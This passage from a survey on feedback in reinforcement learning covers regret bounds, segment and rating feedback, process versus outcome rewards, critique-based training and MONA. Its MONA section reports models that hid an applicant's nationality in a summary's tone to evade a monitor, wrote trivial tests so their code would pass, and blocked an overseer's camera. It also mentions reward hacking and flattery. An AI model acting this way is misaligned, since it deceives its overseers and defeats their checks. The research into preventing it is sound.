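Random mistakes by the teacher do limited harm, because the agent can repeat an attempt and average the feedback. Systematic mistakes are worse. Suppose the right third digit is unusual, and the teacher always "corrects" it to 5. An agent that trusts the teacher rules out 900,000 codes, including the right one, and repeating the question brings the same answer. Xu and colleagues show that if the agent's check is off by a small fixed amount, their upper bound on regret gains a term proportional to the number of attempts, so the average loss may not shrink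 to zero however long the agent trains. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments probably wouldn't meet the assumption of a small, fixed error, because they accepted more wrong answers after the model's training.

A code easily satisfies the third premise because it has one right answer, but mathematics problems often have several valid solutions. A teacher who compares each attempt with a single worked solution will mark a different valid method as wrong from its first step. The agent may then reject a solution that was just as good and learn to reproduce the teacher's.

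The example is also easier than most robot tasks because the agent can repeat the first two steps exactly while it works on the third. A robot on a slippery floor may not repeat its steps exactly, and its small errors can compound.

### When richer feedback is no harder to learn from

It seems obvious that extra information can't hurt, since the agent could ignore it. This is true if the feedback also contains the information in the reward. Xu and colleagues call such feedback *discriminative*. Suppose one hypothesis is true and another is false. The condition is that, for every action,

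(difference between their predicted rewards)² ≤ C × (how much worse the false one fits the feedback)

where C is a constant. In other words, whenever a false hypothesis would mislead the agent about the reward, the feedback counts against it. Xu and colleagues prove that the transfer eluder dimension is then no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension for learning from rewards, once the measure of fit is multiplied by C.

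All the messages about the code meet this condition. "The third digit is wrong" implies that the attempt failed, so an agent that receives it learns at least as much as one that receives only rewards. "Nice handwriting" doesn't meet the condition, because an agent that receives only such compliments never finds out whether its solutions are right. In that case, the transfer eluder dimension can be infinite.

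However, a large dimension doesn't prove that a problem is hard. Suppose a teacher names the best action after every attempt, and the rewards of the other actions could be anything. The dimension is infinite because the agent never learns those other rewards and can keep mispredicting them. But it doesn't need them, because it can take the best action from the second attempt on. The dimension therefore gives an upper limit on regret but no lower limit. The million attempts in the all-or-nothing case are unavoidable because each failure rules out only one code, not because of the dimension.

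### HELiX in Battleship and Minesweeper

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX (Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration), keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent takes the action with the highest reward under the most optimistic hypothesis. That action either earns a high reward or gives the agent a reason to drop that hypothesis.

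No program can list every hypothesis someone could put into words, so the practical version uses a language model. At each turn the model writes three hypotheses, such as "the ship continues to the left", and an action for each. It then scores every action under every hypothesis. The agent chooses an action that scores highest under all three hypotheses or, if there isn't one, the action with the highest score overall.

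In tests on Battleship and Minesweeper, HELiX used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, and had at most 20 moves per game. The model saw hits, misses and revealed squares, but not the points used to score it. HELiX earned more points in both games than the same model writing one hypothesis and one action per turn. It also did better than a version of HELiX without the rule for actions that all the hypotheses agree on.

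Both agents received the same feedback, so the games test how well an agent uses feedback, not how much it benefits from richer feedback. HELiX also used about four times as many tokens, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

In a manual check of ten Battleship games, the true hypothesis was among the model's candidates at about 96% of the steps. This is encouraging for the premise about interpretation, but the messages came from a game program that never makes mistakes, so a person's feedback would be a harder test.

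### Dividing a run into segments

Feedback on a finer scale can sometimes replace feedback on individual parts of an attempt. Suppose the agent trying to find the code learns how many digits are right, but not which ones. It can change one digit at a time and watch the count. If the count rises, the new digit is right, and if it falls, the old one was. The agent needs at most 50 attempts, even though every message is about the whole code, because it does its own credit assignment by comparing attempts.

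Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, found a similar pattern when they divided runs into equal segments and gave the agent feedback after each one. They compared two types of feedback. In one, the agent receives the sum of the rewards in the segment, plus some noise. In the other, it receives a thumbs-up with probability

P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−R))

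and otherwise a thumbs-down, where R is the segment's total reward.

When feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, rating a run in more segments greatly reduces the number of trials an agent needs. Suppose a run has 100 steps, and one policy earns 0.5 points per step while another earns 0.45. If each run gets a single rating, the policies earn 50 and 45 points, and both are practically certain to get a thumbs-up every time, so the agent can't tell them apart. If each five-step segment is rated, they earn 2.5 and 2.25 points per segment and get a thumbs-down 7.6% and 9.5% of the time. The agent can detect this difference within about a hundred runs of each policy.

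Du and colleagues prove that the limit on regret contains the factor

exp(T · r / 2m)

where T is now the number of steps in a run, r is the largest possible reward per step and m is the number of segments. For T = 100 and r = 0.5, the factor is:

| Segments per run | Steps in each | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | About 72 billion |
| 5 | 20 | 148 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.3 |

They also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size. In a simulation with nine states and five actions, regret over 30,000 runs fell rapidly as the number of segments increased.

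With summed rewards, extra segments hardly help, because the agent only needs to identify the policy with the highest total reward over a whole run. More segments give it more observations, but each covers fewer steps, and the two effects roughly cancel out. In a smaller simulation, regret stayed almost the same for small numbers of segments and fell slightly for large ones.

The result for thumbs assumes that the teacher's standard is fixed, but people's standards tend to rise, as MacGlashan and colleagues saw with their virtual dogs. A teacher who is used to runs that score 50 points may well give 45 a thumbs-down, so feedback on a whole run stays informative. Comparing two runs also avoids the problem, because only the difference between them matters. The result for sums assumes that the teacher can add up the value of every step, which few people can do after watching a hundred steps.

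Liu and colleagues extend both results to tasks with too many states to list, provided that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They also let the algorithm choose where to divide each run. Their bound on regret is lowest when the segments are equal in length, because a thumbs-up for a longer segment is more predictable and so less informative. Choosing where to divide a run based on what happens in it barely changes the bound.

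### How many levels a scale should have

Most reward models learn from comparisons, which have two possible answers. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a person who prefers clip A to clip B cannot also say that both are bad. A rating can express this and can carry more information. A five-level rating carries up to about 2.3 bits, while a comparison carries at most one.

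More levels don't always help. White and colleagues trained two simulated robots with computer-generated ratings. For a walking robot, performance improved with more levels, and five or six levels beat comparisons. For a four-legged robot, two or three levels beat comparisons, but adding more made performance worse. The researchers suspect this is because they spaced the levels evenly. In a third task, one of the researchers rated a simulated cheetah's running on scales with two to eight levels. Scales with three to seven levels worked better than those with two or eight. With one rater and three runs per scale, this is weak evidence for any particular number of levels.

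The learning method may be part of the problem. White and colleagues' reward model gives each rating level a band of total reward and pulls every clip with that rating towards the middle of the band. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) proves that this can rule out the person's true reward function, because clips with the same rating can differ in quality.

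The R4 method uses only the order of the levels. It takes one clip from each level, ranks the clips by the reward model's predictions, and trains the model to reduce the average squared difference between rank and rating. If a person rates three clips 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. In simulations, R4's performance stayed stable as the number of levels changed, while the older method's performance got worse.

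R4 also allows the levels to change during training. Early on, when most attempts are poor, the trainer can distinguish bad from very bad. Later, the method merges those levels and adds new ones at the top, which suits a trainer whose standards rise.

Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with the older rating method and three methods that learn from comparisons between two clips, using six simulated robot tasks. R4 reached the highest final performance on four of them. All methods received the same number of labels, so the comparison methods used twice as many clips. But the ratings came from the true reward function and contained no mistakes.

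The researchers also asked eight people to rate 100 clips in one or both of two tasks, using as many rating levels as they liked. They used between 4 and 12, and some put only a single clip in a level. R4 again did better than the older rating method. The participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but none made comparisons, so the study can't show whether rating or comparing is easier. White and colleagues report that people found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing.

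Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* that when people give one multi-level score at the end of each run, an agent's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs. An earlier limit for pass-or-fail scores grows at a similar rate. The proof therefore shows that an agent can learn from a longer scale, but not that it learns faster than it would from pass-or-fail scores.

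### Fewer trials, more work per label

These counts don't include the person's effort. Anyone can see that a code failed to open the lock, and the agent can detect this without a person. To find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, a person has to check every step up to it. Correcting that step also requires knowing what should replace it, and giving the answer requires being able to solve the whole problem.

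Suppose saying "wrong" takes one second, pointing out the first wrong step takes 20 seconds, giving a correction takes a minute and giving the full answer takes five minutes. In the worst case for the six-step problem, the person would spend more than 11 days saying "wrong", 18 minutes pointing out mistakes, 6 minutes giving corrections or 5 minutes giving the full answer. If each correction took four minutes, pointing out mistakes would take the person less time than giving corrections (18 minutes instead of 24), but the agent would need up to 48 more attempts than with corrections.

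Dividing runs into segments also adds work for the person, who has to answer a question about each one. The extra questions can be well worth asking with thumbs, but with summed scores, 20 segments require 20 times as many questions for almost no gain. The length of a segment also affects how hard it is to judge. Du and colleagues suggest that people find it easiest to judge one manoeuvre at a time, such as parking or crossing a junction. Manoeuvres vary in length, so the segments that are easiest to judge may not be the equal ones that are best in theory.

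The kind of feedback people prefer to give also depends on the task. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Jain and colleagues in which people usually preferred to rank a robot's motions when the robot had many possible actions, but preferred to make small improvements themselves when the task was complex.

Trials also differ in how long they take and how much damage they can do. A program that can test a million codes in a second doesn't need anyone to point out the first wrong digit. But if a robot handling mugs takes ten minutes per attempt, 54 failures take nine hours and six take one hour, and any failure might break a mug.

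## Judging each step or only the result in language models

In theory, pointing out an agent's first wrong step can save it an enormous number of trials. Language models are a good place to test this because they write out their reasoning line by line, so a person can mark each line. *Outcome feedback* judges only the final result, while *process feedback* judges each step on the way. Both are evaluative, but they differ in where they fall in time:

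outcome reward = 1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0

process reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r_t is the score for step t.

Outcome feedback and process feedback can differ on the same solution. One model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied six by two. Outcome feedback gives this solution full marks because the answer, 12, is right, but process feedback marks the second step as wrong.

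### Right answers with faulty reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the outcome version, a model with 70 billion parameters wrote many solutions to each problem and trained on those that reached the right answer. In the process version, the same model learned to imitate full solutions written by people.

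Each trained model wrote 96 solutions to each test question. The researchers then took the most common answer or used a reward model to choose one. An *outcome reward model* predicts whether a solution will end in the right answer, and a *process reward model* predicts whether the steps so far are correct. For each model, people also checked the reasoning in 200 solutions that had reached the right answer.

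| Training | How the researchers chose an answer | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written-out solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written-out solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written-out solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

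Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers as training on full solutions, and it needed only one to four tokens of human input per question instead of hundreds. But more of those right answers had faulty reasoning. The error rates for reasoning are rough because the checkers often disagreed. In the first two rows, the rates are 7.9% and 4.8% if a mistake counts only when both checkers saw it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one checker was enough.

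This report counts a written-out solution as a demonstration, so the first two rows compare instruction with evaluation. The last two rows come closer to comparing process feedback with outcome feedback, and they differ little. One reason is that the outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer.

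They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so outcome feedback alone discourages most bad steps. In a conversation, though, a bad step such as manipulating the user may lead to a better rating.

### 800,000 step labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems, a stronger model and far more feedback. People labelled each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral (valid but making no progress). They stopped at the first mistake, so their labels on a wrong solution showed where it first went wrong, like "the third digit is wrong" in the code example. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

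The researchers wanted labels that would teach the reward model something new, so they mostly showed people solutions that the model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

The process reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is right. For example, ten steps that are each 95% likely to be right give a score of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. When the model was used to pick the best of many solutions to each problem, its picks were right for 78.2% of 500 competition-style test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

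The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a fairer test on a smaller scale. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on either step labels or outcome labels for the same solutions. Step labels produced better reward models at every amount of data. The advantage was small when there was little data, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference between the two kinds of labels when they had step labels for only 1,560 solutions.

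Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions. They deliberately didn't use them to train the model that wrote the solutions, so that model couldn't learn to write solutions that the reward models overrate.

### Marking errors by passage and type

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, did train a model on finer feedback. In their first experiment, an existing program rated how toxic a text was from 0 to 1. One model received a single reward at the end of each text. Another received a reward after each sentence:

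reward for a sentence = toxicity before it − toxicity after it

If a text's toxicity is 0.1 at the start, stays there after the first sentence, rises to 0.6 after the second and stays there after the third, the rewards are 0, −0.5 and 0. The penalty falls on the sentence that raised the toxicity. The rewards add up to the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity, so they rank whole texts in the same order as the single reward given at the end.

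The most toxic of four texts had an average toxicity of 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with the single reward and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. Du and colleagues proved that dividing a summed reward into segments hardly helps algorithms designed to use whole-run feedback well. The standard algorithm in this experiment is probably much worse at assigning credit, so it had more to gain from sentence rewards.

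In the second experiment, people marked errors in long answers to factual questions. They marked irrelevant or repetitive text by clause, false or unverifiable statements by sentence, and missing information for the whole answer. The researchers trained a reward model for each type of error and gave the rewards at the end of the clause, sentence or answer. For comparison, they trained another model on people's preferences between whole answers.

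Both kinds of labelling took about six minutes per question, because comparing long answers is slow too. The reward model trained on preferences predicted people's choices only 57% of the time, while the reward model for missing information was right in 71% of comparisons. This suggests people find it easier to agree on what is missing than on which answer is better overall.

On 200 test questions, people judged the answers from finer feedback more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Overall, they preferred these answers in 30.5% of cases (61) and liked them less in 24.5% (49), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that finer feedback improves answers is therefore stronger for specific criteria than for overall quality.

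### DeepSeek-R1 and checkable results

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a first model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without step feedback or demonstrations of reasoning. It received one reward for a correct result and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. A program could check both, judging the result, for instance, by comparing a number with the known answer or running code on test cases.

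R1-Zero learned with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

If correctness is the only reward and four of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same value, including the good steps in a wrong answer. If all 16 are wrong, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

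Despite this crude credit assignment, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 contest problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models early in the project and given them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the company's reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
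- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A model that scores steps invites reward hacking and has to be retrained as the policy changes.

The third reason also applies to learned outcome reward models. DeepSeek avoided these too for reasoning tasks, because it had seen both outcome and step reward models being hacked in large-scale training. Its success is therefore at least as much evidence for checkable rewards over learned ones as for judging outcomes over judging steps. DeepSeek also didn't report a matched run with step feedback, and accuracy on AIME doesn't show how often right answers came from faulty reasoning.

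R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward was based on the reasoning rather than the result, and it slightly reduced performance. For general requests, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek still used learned reward models. It used the preference model only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps because longer use led to reward hacking.

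### Where the question stands in 2026

Recent textbooks disagree about whether outcome or process rewards are easier to hack. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates outcome reward models as easier to hack, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that process rewards are easier to hack if the designer specifies them badly. Both can be right, because a program that checks a number is much harder to fool than a learned outcome or process reward model. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly treats outcome rewards as reliable when the checker is trustworthy, and process reward models as useful but biased.

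Many researchers now judge both the result and the steps, using the result to decide which solutions deserve credit and step scores to adjust that credit. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that process reward models, which score each step, can give high scores to fluent but wrong solutions. Its method removes this bias by centring the scores of wrong solutions, so that they still distinguish better attempts from worse ones but don't reward wrong solutions as a group. The method improved accuracy on several mathematics tests, but it can't yet be used for tasks without checkable answers because it needs to know which solutions are wrong.

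Step labels have also become cheaper because they can now be made without human labellers. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method that has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and labels the step by how often the model reaches the right answer. The label therefore estimates the chance of a correct answer rather than judging the step itself. A false step, such as writing that there are two days in a day, will get a good label if the model usually still reaches the right answer of 12.

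*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge each step and then predict whether the whole solution is right, but rewards only the final prediction. The model learned to find faulty steps anyway, presumably because checking them helps it predict the result. Trained on only 3,200 labelled solutions, it scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, and beat every other trained process reward model in the comparison. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines a small number of step labels with many outcome labels, and accounts for later steps that repair earlier mistakes.

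These results make step judges more practical for mathematics. They are less informative about tasks such as giving advice, where nobody can reliably check the outcome and step feedback would be most valuable. Even in mathematics, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) noted that earlier process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those they had trained on.

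### Learning from written critiques

A score can show which step is wrong but not why, while a written critique can show both. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model with scores alone. The model stopped improving after about 120 training steps, even with eight times as many training questions, and still failed all four attempts at 29% of the questions.

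The researchers then gave the model feedback on its failed attempts and asked it to try again. It solved 7% of those questions when told only that its solution was wrong, and adding the correct final answer made no difference. It solved 55% when given a step-by-step critique of its solution, even though only about 60% of the critiques were valid.

Their algorithm, Critique-GRPO, uses such critiques during training:

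1. The model writes several answers to a question. A checking program or a judge model gives each one a score of 1 or 0 and a critique.
2. If every answer is wrong, the model reads each answer with its critique and writes a revised version.
3. The system scores the revised answers and adds a few to the group, choosing correct ones first.
4. The model trains on the combined group. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score.

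Suppose all seven of a model's first answers are wrong and one revised answer is right. With ordinary GRPO, the model would learn nothing from the seven. Adding the revised answer to the group makes the average reward 1/8, so the revised answer gets +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. Training then makes the model more likely to write the revised answer from the question alone, so it won't need a critique later. It also puts extra weight on tokens in the revised answer to which the model had given low probability.

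Critique-GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B by about 4.5 percentage points more than ordinary GRPO, averaged over eight reasoning tests. When a model wrote its own critiques, it solved 66.7% of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, 16.7 points (five problems) more than with GRPO. With so few problems, the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but the result suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on a stronger critic.

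In the version with a judge model, the critique's verdict also sets the score. If the judge evaluates a solution incorrectly, it can mislead the model and then reward it for following the mistaken critique. A checking program avoids this, but its critique contains only a right-or-wrong verdict and, in one version, the correct answer.

### Self-distillation from feedback

A model can also learn from a critique without writing a revised answer. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, adapt on-policy distillation so that the teacher is the same model given the feedback. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), scores each token as on-policy distillation does, by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's.

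In one example, the user asks for a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the model rereads its answer with this feedback, it assigns the "+ 1" a much lower probability. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2. The rest of the program hardly changes in probability, so its tokens get scores near zero. The scores therefore locate the mistake even though the user never pointed to it.

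On contest programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The feedback consisted of error messages, failed tests and, where available, one of the model's own successful attempts. When the researchers averaged the token values into one number per attempt, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by less. Both the content of the feedback and applying it token by token seemed to help.

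A re-test in October 2026 cast doubt on these gains. As Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, point out, the original experiment tested the model on the same programming problems it had trained on, with some extra test cases. They repeated it with half the problems held back. On the unseen problems, accuracy changed as follows after 200 training steps:

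| Model | GRPO, scores only | SDPO, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

SDPO improved faster at first on the problems it trained on, reproducing the original result. But it also produced fewer distinct solutions to each problem, which suggests that the model was memorising them. Training on one science subject with SDPO lowered average accuracy on other tasks by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

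Adhinarta and colleagues tested only two self-distillation methods, on models with up to 14 billion parameters, so newer versions may do better. The evidence that Critique-GRPO generalises is stronger, because its researchers tested it on separate benchmarks. It also trains on whole revised answers that have earned a score, while SDPO relies on the teacher's assessment of every token. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the teacher affects only the size of each token's update, and the checked result determines its direction.

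### What can go wrong with finer feedback

Judging each step gives labellers more chances to make mistakes than judging only the result. If a labeller judges each step correctly 95% of the time, about 60% of ten-step solutions will have every label right. Labellers for PRM800K had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their labelled data because of disagreements or ambiguous problems. In Wu and colleagues' study, people rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so the reward models judged whole clauses and sentences.

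A model that earns a point for every acceptable step can earn more by writing more steps, like the virtual dog that got praise by walking in circles. In the first phase of collecting PRM800K, some solutions kept adding reasonable steps endlessly while making almost no progress. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward model for irrelevant text, answers became 76% longer because the language model copied passages from its source material. Each copied sentence was accurate, so the model could earn another reward for accuracy.

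One remedy is to reward progress instead of steps. *Potential-based shaping*, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends for reasoning tasks, gives each state s a potential Φ(s), such as an estimate of how much of the problem the model has solved. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the extra rewards along a solution add up to the final potential minus the starting potential, so a detour that returns to the same potential earns nothing extra. If every finished solution has the same potential, the extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but they can still slow learning if the estimates of progress are poor.

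A step judge can only reward steps it recognises as good. Lightman and colleagues see this as an advantage because it encourages reasoning that people can follow. DeepSeek's researchers initially left out human demonstrations because they suspected human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. Both effects are plausible, and which matters more depends on whether people need to understand the reasoning or only use the answer.

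Researchers disagree about the value of hesitation. On one chemistry question, a model trained with GRPO wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "Wait", and got the answer wrong, while a model trained with SDPO got it right in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues treat the shorter style as more efficient. But *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) finds that token-level feedback from a better-informed teacher can damage a model's search for solutions when the model has room to reason at length. *One Symptom, Three Levers* identifies the main failure of self-distillation as a gradual narrowing of the approaches a model can take.

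Acceptable steps don't prove that the model used them to reach its answer. Uesato and colleagues note that written reasoning may not reflect what happens inside the network. A later experiment with loan applications showed that an agent can even hide information in harmless-looking steps.

### Approving steps without rewarding their consequences

A robot might close the curtains in the afternoon, sweep carelessly, and earn a thumbs-up in the evening because its owner can't see the dust. Neither action would work alone. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking* in *MONA* (2025). It can be hard to detect because each action may look harmless and an early one may make later judgements unreliable.

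Judging each action separately isn't enough to prevent it. An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up the rewards, so it will accept a poor reward for closing the curtains if that leads to a better one later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes this incentive. An overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be for the rest of the task, and the agent maximises only

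r_MONA(s, a) = immediate reward + overseer's approval of the action

An agent trained with MONA ignores all later rewards and relies on its overseer to look ahead. TAMER also relies on its trainer for this, but Knox and Stone wanted to make learning from people practical, while MONA is meant to stop the agent from discovering plans that its overseer wouldn't understand. For example, if a robot's owner sees no point in closing the curtains, the robot earns nothing for closing them, however much it would help in the evening.

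The researchers tested this on a language model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended on passing those tests. Suppose the rewards are:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
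| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

An ordinary learner writes trivial tests because they bring a total reward of 1.9, compared with 1.5 for non-trivial tests. When a MONA agent writes the tests, it considers only the reward for that step, which is 0.9 either way, so it has no reason to make them trivial. In the experiment, both agents received the same feedback on each step. Ordinary training led to trivial tests and programs that didn't solve the full problem. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

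In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The ordinary learner scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant it called the debts low, and for an English applicant with the same finances it said they needed "careful consideration". Changing only the nationality in the applications sharply reduced the ordinary learner's accuracy. The MONA agent's accuracy didn't change, and it scored about as well as an agent can without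 using nationality.

The third experiment used a small gridworld in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then get reward for pushing in both. An agent that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box. When the overseer's judgements were less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task. Even then, at some horizons it did the task well without cheating, although a developer outside a gridworld might not know the horizon at which cheating begins.

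MONA stops working if approval depends on an action's actual consequences. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers passed each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, because this led to better decisions. Asking a more knowledgeable judge can cause the same problem. If traders in a prediction market notice the hidden code, they may correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer will approve the summary without knowing why. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that the overseer predict an action's usefulness without seeing its consequences.

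MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. The programming agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and a chatbot could still flatter its user in a single reply. Shorter steps leave less room for such hacks, but they require more judgements and make it harder for the agent to carry out a plan that the overseer hasn't foreseen.

That last restriction is MONA's main drawback. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first thought was a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer who relied on expert opinion would probably have rejected it, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. The agent could still outperform its overseer, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have devised, but it would miss good strategies that nobody can recognise in advance. In January 2025, Farquhar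 and colleagues thought that MONA's benefits didn't justify this drawback for most systems of the time, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They expected MONA to become necessary once agents could hack rewards in ways that people couldn't detect or correct.

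## Experiments that compare or combine the three kinds

Outcome feedback and process feedback are both evaluative, so comparing them doesn't show whether a teacher would do better to instruct or describe. Few experiments have tested all three kinds on the same task. In one that did, teachers sent chat messages to learners who were collecting coloured shapes in a game.

### Teaching by chat message

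Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs play ten rounds each, which produced 1,040 messages. An object's colour determined whether it was good or bad, and its shape determined how good or bad it was. The learner had eight seconds per round, enough to reach one corner of the screen and pick up some or all of the five objects there.

Evaluation was the most common kind of message overall and instruction the rarest. Teachers described a lot early in the game, switched to evaluation as the learners improved, and shifted back towards description when learners did badly in the sixth round. This makes sense because a description, unlike praise, is useful even when the learner hasn't done anything worth praising.

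The game didn't suit instructions, because each round offered 124 possible collections of objects. When teachers did send instructions, they only pointed to a group of objects, as in "Top left would have been better".

To learn from these messages, a program first measures each message's sentiment ζ, a number between −30 and +30. It then works out which kinds of object the message refers to and records their shares in a list *f*, which sums to one. If *w* is the list of values the learner is trying to find, the model assumes that

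ζ = f · w + noise

and updates its estimates by Bayes' rule. Every value starts at 0, with a standard deviation of 5. The messages and sentiments below come from the experiment, but the collected objects are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Message | Sentiment | What the message refers to | New estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep it up excellent" | +17 | What the robot just collected: three pink squares, two yellow circles | Pink squares +18.9, yellow circles +12.6 |
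| "Top left would have been better" | +17 | Everything in that corner: five different objects | +15.5 each |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | +13 | Light-blue squares | +12.7 |

If yellow circles are bad, the praise has misled the learner about them, and the learner needs another message to find out. The instruction misleads the learner in the same way about any bad objects in the top left corner, while the description affects only one estimate.

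A second version of the learner, which Sumers and colleagues call pragmatic, also treats a bare "pink circles" as praise for pink circles, and after each message it lowers its estimates for everything the teacher didn't mention. The researchers gave both versions randomly chosen messages of one kind at a time and tested them on 100 new levels after each message. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score.

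| Messages | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | 38.7 | 50.4 |
| Descriptive | 40.6 | 58.2 |
| Instructional | 16.7 | 31.7 |
| All kinds | 40.5 | 52.5 |

When the learner took descriptions literally, they worked only slightly better than evaluations. Most of their advantage came from the pragmatic learner's assumption that teachers mention what matters. The pragmatic learner did worse with a mixture of messages than with descriptions alone.

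The low score for instructions is weak evidence about instructions in general. The instructions came from only about 60 rounds, and naming a corner is a poor substitute for naming the right objects. An owner who tells a robot to charge in the living room doesn't have that problem. The teachers also chose what kind of message to send, so the evaluations tended to follow better rounds than the descriptions did.

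In a live test with 148 new participants, the pragmatic learner scored 42.8 on average and the literal learner scored 34.7. Human learners scored 44.3, but they had the advantage of seeing their scores after each round.

### Six types of simulated feedback

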